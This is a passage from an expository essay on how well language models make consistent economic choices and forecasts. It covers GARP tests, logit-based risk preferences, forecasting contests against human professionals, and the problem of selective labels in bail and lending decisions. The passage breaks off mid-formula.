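The index depends on the worst cycle, so one careless round can determine the whole score. Another flaw, which Andrews (2026) notes in *Revealed Rationality*, is that the index can equal 1 despite a GARP violation if a rejected bundle cost exactly as much as the one the subject bought. Drawing prices at random makes such ties practically impossible.

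Scores also depend on the task, so a fair comparison needs people and programs to do the same one. Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, applied the GARP test to an older experiment in which 154 people each made 50 choices among three goods. Only 20 satisfied GARP, and the average index was 0.870. A task with two goods and fewer rounds gives fewer chances to be inconsistent, so a program that scores 0.99 on it has not necessarily outperformed those 154 people.

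### GPT-3.5 and 347 people

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran such a comparison in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, using GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. In each of four tasks, the model divided 100 points between two goods over 25 rounds with random prices. The pairs of goods were two risky assets; money today and money in a month; money for itself and money for a stranger; and meat and tomatoes. The researchers repeated each set of 25 rounds 100 times. They also gave the tasks to 347 people from a representative US sample, randomly assigning some to versions with different wording.

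| Average efficiency index | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, prices restated | GPT-3.5, list of options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Self and stranger | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

GPT-3.5 was slightly more consistent than people in the standard version. Passing the test by chance was unlikely, since 99.9% of simulated subjects who chose at random violated GARP. To check that the model was not just spending everything on one good, Chen and colleagues also measured whether it bought less of a good when its price rose. It did so more reliably than people.

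But small changes in presentation undid this advantage. The standard version gave prices in the form "1 point = X units". When the researchers wrote "Y points = 1 unit" instead, with the same budgets, the model's scores fell in every domain. They also fell when the model had to pick from a list of 11 bundles. These changes made people less consistent too, but by a smaller amount. It is hard to call the model's advantage of two or three hundredths on one wording better decision-making if rewording the prices lowers its score by between one and three tenths.

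GPT-3.5's choices also look oddly similar across domains, whether it was dividing money with a stranger or buying meat and tomatoes. The utility functions that Chen and colleagues estimated for each domain imply that, when one good is half the price of the other, GPT-3.5 would spend between 65 and 70 points on the cheaper good in all four domains. People would spend about 73 points on meat, about 87 on themselves, and nearly all their points on money today, if each of these were the cheaper option.

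The model may have divided the points in proportion to the numbers in the prompt. If a point buys 0.8 units of one good and 0.4 of the other, this rule gives a split of 67 to 33. The same rule would go wrong if prices were given as points per unit, because the larger number would then belong to the more expensive good. This is a guess, since Chen and colleagues did not study how the model arrived at its answers. They suggest other causes, such as a tendency to split things equally in unfamiliar tasks. Whatever the cause, a high score shows that some utility function fits the choices, not that the model has preferences about meat.

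### Reading preferences from internal scores

By 2026 researchers had begun to look at the numbers behind a model's choices. A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. For every token it could produce next, it computes a score called a logit. If the only possible answers are "A" and "B", with logits $u_A$ and $u_B$, then at the standard setting the odds are

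$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = e^{\,u_A-u_B}.$$

Equal logits give even odds, and a gap of 1 gives odds of about 2.7 to 1. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that the formula relating logits to odds is the same one economists have used since the 1970s to describe people's choices. Economists have to infer people's utilities from what they choose, whereas anyone with access to a language model's internals can read its logits directly.

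Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between two investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely returns vary. Each model had to answer with a single letter. For seven open models, they recorded the logits. For five others, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, they generally had to ask the same question 20 times or more and count the answers. They asked each question in both orders and combined the results to cancel out any bias toward the first option.

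They then fitted a utility function with one parameter for risk aversion. A portfolio with expected return $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, both in percent, has utility

$$V = \mu - \beta(\mu^2+\sigma^2),$$

and the gap between the logits is $\kappa$ times the gap in $V$. A positive $\beta$ means risk aversion, and $\kappa$ measures how decisive the model is.

All twelve models were risk-averse, with $\beta$ between 0.0031 and 0.0114. Given a choice between a cautious portfolio with an expected return of 6% and a standard deviation of 10%, and a bold one with 10% and 30%, anyone with $\beta$ below about 0.0046 should choose the bold one. For Qwen 3 (8B), a small model from Alibaba with the lowest estimate, the bold portfolio is equivalent to a certain return of about 7.1%. For Ministral 3, from the French company Mistral and with the highest estimate, it is equivalent to a certain loss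 of about 1.3%. The two models would therefore choose different portfolios for a saver, and neither choice would be an error.

The models ranked the options sensibly. When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, every model gave it the higher probability. (This test is slightly stricter than ordinary dominance, since someone who likes risk might prefer the other portfolio.) Preference cycles were rare. Eleven of the models ranked at least 95% of the relevant triples consistently, and Claude 4.5 Haiku ranked 86% consistently.

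But a model that ranks options correctly can still choose the wrong one. Llama 3.1 (8B), a small model from Meta, has a perfect score for respecting higher return and lower risk, but its $\kappa$ is only 0.039. Its estimated utility function implies that, at the standard randomness setting, it would choose a portfolio with a return of 8% and a standard deviation of 30% over one with a return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20% about 42% of the time. Setting the randomness to zero would fix this, since the model would then always give the answer with the higher score.

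### Position, extra options and wording

The models did much worse when Buchanan and Foster changed things that should not matter. When two portfolios are identical, a model should give each portfolio's letter a probability of one half, but most models strongly favoured one letter, usually the first. Buchanan and Foster write that this has no economic consequence, because the investor gets the same portfolio either way.

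Their appendix shows that the problem is wider. In seven open models, they counted how often a model picked the same position after the two portfolios swapped places. This never happened when one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It happened in 14% of cases where higher return came with higher risk, and in 42% of cases where the two options were about equally good by the model's own estimated utility. The 42% matters little, since the wrong choice in a near-tie is only slightly worse, but the 14% includes real differences in how much risk an investor takes.

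Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others also shouldn't affect the choice between those two. In Gemma 4, an open model from Google, it shifted the odds between them by an average factor of about fifteen. Llama 3.1 (8B) did best on this test, with the odds typically changing by less than a fifth. But this is partly because it has weak preferences about everything, so the third portfolio had less to change.

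Rewording the question could change the estimated attitude to risk. Buchanan and Foster tried two other versions, a compact table and a more neutral sentence. For Gemma 4, $\beta$ stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050. For Ministral 3, it fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043 with either new wording, which is enough to switch it from the cautious portfolio to the bold one in the example above. For Llama 3.1 (8B), it fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002 with the table, so a fairly cautious investor became almost risk-neutral. The table changed this model's estimate by a factor of about 60, while estimates across all twelve models differ by less than a factor of four with the original wording. For some models, it therefore seems wrong to describe a risk attitude without giving the wording of the question.

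### Human-like answers

Models that learn from human writing may also pick up human habits of choice. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave sixteen classic questions from psychology to twelve models released between 2022 and 2024. They collected 100 answers to each question from each model. Six questions were about preferences and ten were about beliefs, such as how much to trust a small sample.

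In a question from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, a person imagines receiving $1,000 and chooses between a certain gain of $500 and an even chance of gaining $1,000. The person then imagines receiving $2,000 instead and chooses between a certain loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. In both cases the choice is between ending up with $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain gain in the first case and gamble in the second. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same in all 100 runs. Llama 3 (70B) took the certain amount in both cases in every run.

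The larger and newer models tended to answer the preference questions more like people and the belief questions correctly more often. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly human-like answers to five of the six preference questions and mostly correct answers to all ten belief questions. Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may make answers about preferences more human-like, and that more data and computing power may make answers about beliefs more accurate, but they did not test either idea. The questions are also famous, so the models' training data may well have included discussions of them.

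A human-like choice is not necessarily a worse one in these experiments. All four leading models avoided unknown odds in a version of Ellsberg's urn, a choice that some decision theorists defend. The scoring also favours caution, because Bini and colleagues count only taking the certain amount in both of Kahneman and Tversky's questions as rational. Someone who gambled in both would be just as consistent, though fond of risk. The reversal between gains and losses is harder to defend, because only the description differs.

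Asking the models to be rational helped only a little. Bini and colleagues told them to think like a rational investor who uses expected utility. This raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points on questions about preferences and 3.3 points on questions about beliefs. Telling them to think like an ordinary retail investor lowered the share on preference questions by 3.9 points.

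On three questions about risk, a four-step explanation of how to calculate expected utility worked no better than the short instruction. A summary of the human errors that Kahneman and Tversky had found, with a warning to avoid them, did worse, cutting rational answers by about 29% and increasing human-like ones by about 20%. The warning may have prompted the errors it described. Newer models follow instructions much better, so this result may not hold for them.

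Giving a model a character to play has mixed effects on consistency. Chen and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to act as characters such as a young child, an elderly person or someone with a college education, and its scores on the budget test barely changed. Andrews reports that a 2025 study by Wen found that models became substantially less consistent when they took on expert roles such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert". This is a problem for companies, which often begin their instructions to a model by giving it a professional role. Andrews recommends keeping the role fixed within each test, because choices made in different roles need not be consistent with each other.

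### Models that reason before answering

A model that must answer with one letter cannot write out any reasoning first. Buchanan and Foster compare such an answer to a person's quick, intuitive judgement, and they chose models that do not reason before they answer. Their estimates therefore describe what a model does by default when its instructions leave the choice open. An agent that manages a portfolio would normally write out its reasoning first, and might calculate explicitly with the utilities if someone told it what they were.

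Buchanan and Foster let four models explain themselves before choosing. All four then showed a stronger preference for options in a particular position, and one switched the side it preferred. Estimated risk aversion fell by more than 40% in two models and rose by about a quarter in the other two. The models had only 8 or 9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is tiny by current standards, so leading systems may behave differently.

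The evidence on stronger reasoning is more encouraging. Andrews, Tak and colleagues (2026) tested models on von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and found widespread violations, but substantially fewer when the models used more tokens for reasoning. We would expect this if many inconsistencies are mistakes that further reasoning can correct. Two reasoning models could still disagree about risk, because more reasoning cannot settle whether $\beta$ should be 0.003 or 0.011.

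There are still few tests of the strongest current models, and the older results probably understate how consistent those models are. The budget test checks only whether some utility function fits the choices. The economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito published a stricter test in 2015, which checks whether a single set of probabilities and a single utility function for money can explain all of someone's choices between uncertain payments. In August 2026, Andrews could find no case of anyone applying this test or a related one to a language model.

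### Choosing a risk attitude

Andrews proposes using such tests in training as well as in evaluation. A developer could generate thousands of artificial budget problems, compute the efficiency index of the model's answers, and penalise the model when the index is below 1. Nobody would have to supply correct answers, because the penalty depends only on whether the model's choices are consistent with one another. This also means the penalty cannot steer the model towards any particular preferences, and a program that puts all its money on the first asset would receive no penalty.

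Buchanan and Foster show how to add the missing part in a simple setting. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 (8B), which means they trained the existing model further on new examples. For each pair of portfolios, they calculated the logit gap implied by a chosen value of $\beta$ and adjusted the model to bring its own gap closer to it. They also penalised the model for favouring an option because of its position and for reacting to an irrelevant third option.

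They did this for two targets, an almost risk-neutral 0.0001 and a more cautious 0.0045. On portfolios not seen in training, the estimates were 0.000087 and 0.00456. Both models also became almost indifferent between identical portfolios, as they should be. The more cautious model became slightly less consistent in another respect, with 5 of 120 triples now forming cycles. The new portfolios had the same format as the training examples, so the experiment does not show that the models would keep these attitudes when giving advice in conversation or deciding how much stock to order.

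Someone also has to choose the target. Given the cautious and bold portfolios from earlier, the nearly risk-neutral model would take the bold one about 98% of the time, and the cautious model about half the time. The first model might suit a young investor with a large income but would be a bad choice for someone who retires next year and will need the money. Both models do well on nearly all the consistency tests, so those tests would not help either investor choose between them.

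## Forecasting contests and the probabilities behind a decision

The young investor and the retiree disagree about how much risk to take, but both want to know how likely shares are to lose a fifth of their value next year. As with loan repayments, they can check a forecaster's record without settling that disagreement.

### Calibration and proper scores

Suppose a café gets 200 deliveries in a year and 60 of them come late. The day before each delivery, three programs estimate the probability that it will be late. The first always gives 0.3. The second gives 0.9 for 50 of the deliveries, 45 of which come late, and 0.1 for the other 150, 15 of which come late. The third gives 1 for the same 50 deliveries and 0 for the rest.

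The first two programs are both perfectly calibrated, but the first is no help in deciding when to buy spare milk. The Brier score (the average squared error) is 0.21 for the first and 0.09 for the second. The third program is wrong 20 times out of 200 and scores 0.10, slightly worse than the second because it is overconfident.

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who thinks an event has probability $p$ and reports $q$ expects a Brier score of

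$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2 = p(1-p)+(q-p)^2,$$

which is lowest when $q=p$. With a belief of 0.7, an honest report has an expected score of 0.21, and rounding up to certainty raises it to 0.30. Not every plausible rule works this way. If a contest used the plain distance between forecast and result, the honest report would have an expected score of 0.42 and the exaggerated one 0.30, so forecasters would do better to exaggerate.

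Another proper rule is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalizes confident mistakes much more than the Brier score does. Suppose a flood happens after one program gave it a probability of 0.01 and another gave it 0.001. Their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.980 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −6.9. An insurer of rare losses would probably care about the difference. As with the two credit models earlier, a better average score does not necessarily help every decision-maker.

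In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of problems in mathematics, that year, and it did. One such surprise is only weak evidence of poor calibration, because events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. Alexander (2026) adds in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best forecasters of both kinds have underestimated AI progress every year, which is harder to attribute to luck. A company deciding how much to invest in AI should be wary of forecasts of AI progress, even from forecasters with excellent records on other subjects.

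### From formulas to language models

Psychologists were comparing human and statistical predictions long before language models existed. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed between 16 and 20 studies of questions such as whether a student would do well or a prisoner would break parole. In all but one, a simple formula roughly matched or beat the trained professionals. In a 2000 meta-analysis of 136 such studies, William Grove and colleagues found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the professionals in 6% to 16%.

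A formula always gives the same answer to the same facts, but people often don't. Meehl also described a case where a person should overrule the formula. It predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, but the person knows the professor has just broken a leg.

People had to collect the facts for those formulas and turn them into numbers. A language model that forecasts world events has to find its own evidence, and early models couldn't. LSE's *Who is the better forecaster* (2023) describes a contest that GPT-4 lost to a human crowd, possibly because it could not keep up with the news. Current forecasting systems usually put a general model inside a program that directs its research. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) mentions one that read election results in Amharic for a question about Ethiopia and checked Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. A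 program that does this kind of research has a fair chance of finding exceptional facts like the broken leg. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with the company behind that system, estimates that a language model can do a week of a person's research in half an hour.

### Professional forecasters and bots

The forecasting site Metaculus runs a public contest, the Metaculus Cup, several times a year. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) that AI systems took the top two places in the edition that ended in September, the first time an AI had won.

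The Cup is a weak test of who forecasts better. It has only a few dozen questions, most entrants are amateurs, and the scoring rewards forecasting early and often, which is easier for a program. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd out of 1,130 entrants in the spring Cup, but it also came 33rd among the 54 who had forecast more than three quarters of the questions.

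A separate Metaculus series, FutureEval, compares ten professional forecasters with a team of ten bots. Metaculus chooses the professionals for their past accuracy and clear explanations. For the comparison held between January and April 2026, described in *FutureEval spring results*, the organisers ranked 173 bots on questions the professionals did not see, and took the best ten. Both teams then forecast 99 other questions. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it, while the bots had the last hour and a half and could not see the professionals' forecasts. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

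If the bots give probability $b$ to what happens and the professionals give it $h$, the bots score $100\ln(b/h)$. A negative average means the professionals did better. The summer results come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

| Season | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
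| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

(Wilson gives a p-value of 0.935 for the summer, which implies roughly the interval shown.)

The bots would score −20 if they gave a probability of 0.49 to an event that happened and the professionals gave it 0.60. They would score −0.26 if they gave it 0.598. The professionals' lead in the summer was therefore negligible, but the interval is wide enough to allow a modest advantage for either side. Chance could easily explain the improvement from spring to summer, but not the improvement since 2025.

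In the spring, the professionals did better than the bots on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, so someone who picked bots without checking their records would have done much worse than someone who hired the professionals. The professionals may have used AI themselves, since De Neufville says that top forecasters already use it to find information and supplement their analysis.

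ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's name for people with exceptional forecasting records. Answering 50% to every question scores 50, and perfect foresight scores 100. Harford (2026) reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that superforecasters typically score 68.9, compared with 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for language models with no special preparation.

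Harford explains that a forecaster who gave 68.9% to each of a series of events that all happened would score 68.9. A calibrated forecaster could get the same score with more confident answers, so the superforecasters' score doesn't necessarily mean they were timid. Giving 68.9% to an event that happens produces a squared error of about 0.097, which is also the average error of a calibrated forecaster who always answers either 89% or 11%. For the ordinary person's score of 62.8, the equivalent answers are 83% and 17%.

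The comparison with superforecasters is less direct than the one at Metaculus because the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems are now answering different ones. The organisers adjust for differences in difficulty between the questions, but they say in the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) that this adjustment grows less reliable over time. They planned to collect new human forecasts in the autumn.

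Some of the questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price works as a probability. *The copier line* reports that 442 of ForecastBench's 527 entrants did worse than the market price they could see, and that none demonstrably beat it. Anyone could have done well on those questions by copying the price. A system that only matches the market price adds very little for a company that can look it up for free.

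### Interest rates, inflation and earnings

Most contest questions are about politics, sport or technology, but some are close to ordinary business forecasting. FutureEval's questions have included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and what petrol would cost in the United States in April. The bots beat the professionals by 3.47 points on the spring's numerical questions, although there were fewer than thirty such questions.

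ForecastBench also generates questions automatically from data series, including the economic database FRED and share prices from Yahoo Finance. AI systems matched the superforecasters on these questions in May 2026, and 17 entries were ahead of them in early results by July. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that such questions suit language models because they mainly require looking up a lot of data and working out how often similar things have happened. Many business forecasts, such as how much milk a café will need, mostly involve the same work.

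Harford reports that AI systems match the market at forecasting interest-rate decisions. The market is hard to beat because traders lose money when they are wrong. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that an AI that relies on market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves. In its example, which involves the US Federal Reserve, superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and turned out to be right. One example can't establish a general advantage, and Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions. *Not So Fast* also cites the professionals' large lead at Metaculus, but that lead has since almost disappeared.

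A more useful test is whether an AI's forecasts add information to the market price. Flahavan, in *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level*, describes a system that the investment firm Bridgewater presented in November 2025. It did worse than the consensus on heavily traded prediction markets, but combining its forecasts with the market price gave better results than the price alone. A decision-maker could therefore benefit from a forecaster that is less accurate than the market, provided the two make different mistakes.

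For inflation, the usual human benchmark is the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia sends to economists every quarter. In a 2024 paper, Miguel Faria-e-Castro and Fernando Leibovici of the St. Louis Fed compared the survey's forecasts for 2019 to 2023 with those from PaLM, an early Google model. PaLM had smaller errors in most years. But they produced its forecasts after the fact by asking it to use only information from before each date, and later data in its training may still have influenced them.

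Stock analysts publish estimates of company earnings, which provide a human benchmark for machine forecasts. Jules van Binsbergen, Xiao Han and Alejandro Lopez-Lira (2023) forecast earnings with a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees, and used the results to measure analysts' errors. The analysts were too optimistic on average, and more so for earnings further in the future. The program used the analysts' estimates among its inputs, so it was partly learning to correct their bias and did not replace them.

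The analysts' bias may be deliberate. Nobody pays them by a proper scoring rule, and an optimistic estimate can help them stay on good terms with a company's managers. An analyst might privately expect earnings of $1.90 a share and publish $2.00. If the program predicted $1.90, its forecast would be better than the published one but no better than the analyst's own belief.

### Umbrellas and rain dances

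Calculating expected utility requires the probability of each outcome under each available action, written $P_A(o)$ in the formula at the start. Most contest questions are only about $P(o)$, which doesn't specify an action. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) explains when that is enough. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs to know only the chance of rain, because the umbrella won't affect it. But to decide whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought, a person needs to know whether dancing causes rain.

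They express the difference in a formula. Let $X_0$ be the action, $Y$ the outcome it may affect and $\pi$ the payoff, which depends on both. The effect on the payoff of doing slightly more of the action is

$$\frac{d\pi}{dX_0} = \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial X_0}(Y) + \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial Y}\,\frac{\partial Y}{\partial X_0}.$$

The first term is the direct effect, such as the benefit of holding an umbrella, and calculating it requires predicting $Y$. The second is the effect that comes through changing $Y$, and it requires causal knowledge. The second term is zero for the umbrella, and the first is zero for a rain dance that costs nothing.

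Kleinberg and colleagues' main example of an umbrella problem is hip and knee replacement. Recovery takes months, so the operation does little for a patient who will die within the year. The researchers trained a statistical model on the records of 65,395 older Americans and tested it on 32,695 others. Overall, 4.2% of patients died between one and twelve months after the operation, but among the 5% whom the model rated riskiest, 35.8% did. The researchers left out deaths in the first month because the surgery may have caused some of them, and including those would have made this partly a rain-dance problem.

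They then simulated reassigning operations from the riskiest tenth of patients to eligible patients at ordinary risk. Across Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, this would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 patients who would have survived the year, or nearly four for every futile operation avoided. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends partly on how bad it is to wait with a painful knee, which the model can't predict.

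Many business decisions depend on how an action changes the outcome, and an accurate forecast can be misleading about that. Suppose a café sells 200 sandwiches on a dry day and would sell 120 on a wet one, but the manager offers a discount whenever it rains, which raises wet-day sales to 150. A program that learns from the café's records will correctly forecast 150 sandwiches on days with a discount and 200 on days without one. If the manager uses those forecasts to decide whether to keep the discount, it will seem to reduce sales by 50 sandwiches a day, when it actually raises them by 30. Recording the weather wouldn't fix this, because the café has never had a wet day without a discount. The manager would have to skip the discount on a few wet days and compare sales.

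Conditional forecasts, which estimate the chance of one thing if another happens, are closer than ordinary forecasts to what a decision-maker needs. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year ago, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute expect gradual improvement but think AI is still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions.

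Even a perfect conditional forecast may not answer a causal question. In Alexander's example, a forecast might correctly predict a bad economy if the Democrats win an election, but only because a bad economy makes voters reject a Republican government and then continues after the election. One remedy is to forecast many combinations of circumstances and compare cases that differ only in who wins. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a panel of people but feasible for an AI. This works only if the circumstances include everything important that affects both the vote and the economy, and Alexander knows of no studies of how well it works in practice.

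The institute plans to study the problem with *Freeciv*, a computer game about building a civilisation. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on to see what the decision caused, which they can't do with a real economy.

### Questions without answers

Contest organisers choose questions that will have a clear answer, usually within a few months. Even so, Metaculus had to cancel 30 of the 327 questions in the spring tournament. Prediction markets have a similar limit because they can pay out only on something people can observe. A café owner deciding whether to sign a ten-year lease wants to know whether the neighbourhood will still suit the café in year eight. A forecaster's record on questions that close in three months is limited evidence of how well the forecaster can predict that.

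De Neufville adds that the probability of a single outcome is hard to use on its own. People making decisions also need to know why an outcome is likely, what would change its probability and how the alternatives compare. AI may help because it is cheap. The café owner could ask an AI system for forecasts for twenty possible sites, which would cost far too much from a panel of superforecasters.

Better forecasts may also be a poor way to spend money. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023) considers a school system that predicts which students are at risk of not graduating on time, so that counsellors can help them. The school could improve its predictions, hire more counsellors, or improve the help they give. Suppose it has places for 100 students, and 60 of those it selects need help. A better model might raise that to 70. Doubling the number of places might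 reach another 40 students in need, even if the model is less accurate about the second hundred. The better investment depends on what each option costs and how much the counselling helps, and measuring the effect of counselling is again a causal question.

Some forecasts can never be checked. If the café owner leases one of the twenty sites, the owner can check the forecast for that site against the café's profits, but nobody will find out what the café would have earned at the other nineteen.

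## Records of past human decisions in bail and lending

Banks and courts face the café owner's problem on a much larger scale. Researchers can use their records to work out what an algorithm would have decided in each of a huge number of cases. But a bank knows only whether its borrowers repaid, not whether the applicants it refused would have. Economists call this the problem of selective labels. The human decisions determined which outcomes anyone could observe, and such decisions are rarely random.

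### The applicants a bank refused

Suppose 200 people with identical files apply for the usual loan, on which the bank gains 10 if the borrower repays and loses 60 if not. A loan officer meets all of them, lends to 100 and refuses the other 100. Of the borrowers, 92 repay, and the bank makes 440. A model trained on these records will estimate that applicants with this file repay 92% of the time. This is above the risk-neutral lender's cutoff of 85.7%, so the model recommends lending to all 200.

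Whether this is good advice depends on how many of the 100 people the officer turned away would have repaid, which the bank's records don't show. If they would also have repaid 92% of the time, the model would double the profit to 880. But perhaps the officer refused them because they were vague about what the money was for, and only 70 would have repaid. Lending to them would then have lost 1,100.

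A more lenient colleague's records can help narrow this down. Suppose the bank assigns applicants by rota, and the colleague also saw 200 people with this file and lent to 180, of whom 153 repaid. Between 153 and 173 of that group would have repaid if all had received loans, depending on the 20 the colleague refused. The rota makes the two groups alike apart from chance, so the same should be true of the first officer's 200. The first officer lent to 92 people who repaid, which leaves between 61 and 81 of the 100 refused applicants who would have repaid. Even with 81, lending to them would have lost 330, so the officer was right to refuse them and the model was wrong.

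Comparing decision-makers only works if they differ in leniency and their cases are assigned without regard to who the applicants are. Lenders often send different kinds of applicant to different underwriters, which rules out a simple comparison, so courts have been more convenient to study.

### Bail in New York

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will await trial at home or in jail. American judges make millions of these decisions a year, so researchers have many similar cases to study. In New York City, a rotation calendar assigns judges to court shifts, and lawyers have little influence over which judge hears a case. Assignment is therefore close to random among cases in the same courtroom and shift, which lets researchers compare judges fairly. Judges there were also supposed to consider only whether a defendant would fail to appear in court, an outcome that is easy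 to record.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used New York City's records of arrests from November 2008 to November 2013, about 758,000 of which required a decision about release. The researchers trained a program to predict each defendant's risk from facts such as the current charge and the criminal record. The program used gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors of the earlier ones. It could learn only from defendants whom judges had released, and the researchers tested it on cases it had not seen.

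Judges and the program disagreed most strikingly about the riskiest defendants. Judges released about half of the 1% of defendants whom the program rated riskiest, and more than half of those released failed to appear in court.

To deal with selective labels, Kleinberg and colleagues sorted the judges into five groups by leniency. In a hypothetical example, lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants, of whom 18 fail to appear, and stricter judges release 80, of whom 14 fail to appear. The program jails the ten it rates riskiest among the 90 whom the lenient judges released. If seven of those ten were among the 18 who failed to appear, 11 failures remain among 80 released defendants, compared with 14 for the stricter judges. This comparison doesn't require guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved, because the program only jails people whose behaviour after release is on record.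 However, it also keeps the lenient judges' decisions to jail the other ten, so this tests a lenient judge and a program together.

The best-known results come from a simulation in which the program makes all the decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues found that it could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Crime here mainly means failure to appear in court. If judges jail 28 of every 100 defendants, a 41.9% reduction would lower that to about 16. Every category of crime fell in the simulations, including violent crime, and the program could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

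No court followed the program. In the simulation, it releases some people whom judges had jailed, so the researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved from the behaviour of similar people whom judges had released. The same kind of estimate would have misled the bank about its 100 refused applicants. The comparison between strict and lenient judges provides some evidence that the program's advantage is real, but I would treat the two percentages as estimates of what is possible under good conditions, not as forecasts.

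### When a judge who looks wrong may be right

Reducing crime while jailing the same number of people is an improvement for anyone who cares only about those two outcomes, but a judge may also care about other things. Kleinberg and colleagues introduced the term "omitted payoff" for something that matters to the human decision-maker but is missing from the score used to compare decision-makers.

We can write a judge's choice in the same way as the lender's. Let $a$ be the cost of jailing someone who would have come to court, $b$ the cost of releasing someone who then fails to appear, and $p$ the probability of failure. Releasing the defendant is better if $pb < (1-p)a$, which means

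$$p < \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

With $a=1$ and $b=3$, the judge should release anyone whose risk is below 0.25. Suppose the judge thinks it is twice as bad to jail a parent of young children unnecessarily as to jail anyone else unnecessarily. Then $a=2$ for these parents, and their cutoff rises to 0.40. The judge will release a parent with a risk of 0.35 and jail a childless defendant with a risk of 0.30. A program scored on failures to appear would count that as an error, even though the judge got both people's risks right.

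Some omitted payoffs matter to the judge but not to the public. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail decisions made with and without an algorithm's recommendation. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 50% in marginal cases. Albright attributes this to the recommendation shielding judges from blame if a defendant they release is later arrested for a violent crime. A judge who jails people to avoid bad headlines may still be maximising expected utility, but for themselves rather than for the public.

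The other possibility is that the decision-maker has private information, meaning facts missing from the records. For example, a judge might notice that a defendant's employer has come to court to vouch for them. The program gives this defendant the same risk as everyone else with a similar record, while the judge correctly gives a lower one. It can be impossible to tell from the records whether private information changed the probability or an omitted payoff changed the cutoff.

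### Rambachan's test

*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) works out when these explanations are not enough to justify a judge's decisions. If no combination of preferences and private information could justify the decisions with accurate beliefs about risk, the judge is making what Rambachan calls systematic prediction mistakes.

The test needs one assumption about preferences. The researcher divides the recorded facts about a defendant into those that may affect how much the judge minds each kind of error, $x$, and those that affect only the judge's estimate of risk, $w$. For example, $x$ might be race and age, and $w$ the criminal record. Under this assumption, a judge may be as lenient as they like towards the young, or discriminate by race, but must apply the same cutoff to defendants of the same race and age.

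Call that cutoff $t(x)$. A judge who maximises expected utility releases people whose risk, given everything the judge knows, is at most $t(x)$, and jails people whose risk is at least $t(x)$. If those estimates are accurate, the average estimate for a group equals the group's actual failure rate. So within each $x$, no group of released defendants can have a failure rate above the cutoff, and no group of jailed defendants can have one below it. Let $R(x,w)$ be the failure rate among released defendants, and $\bar J(x,w)$ the highest rate that jailed defendants could have had. Then for every $x$,

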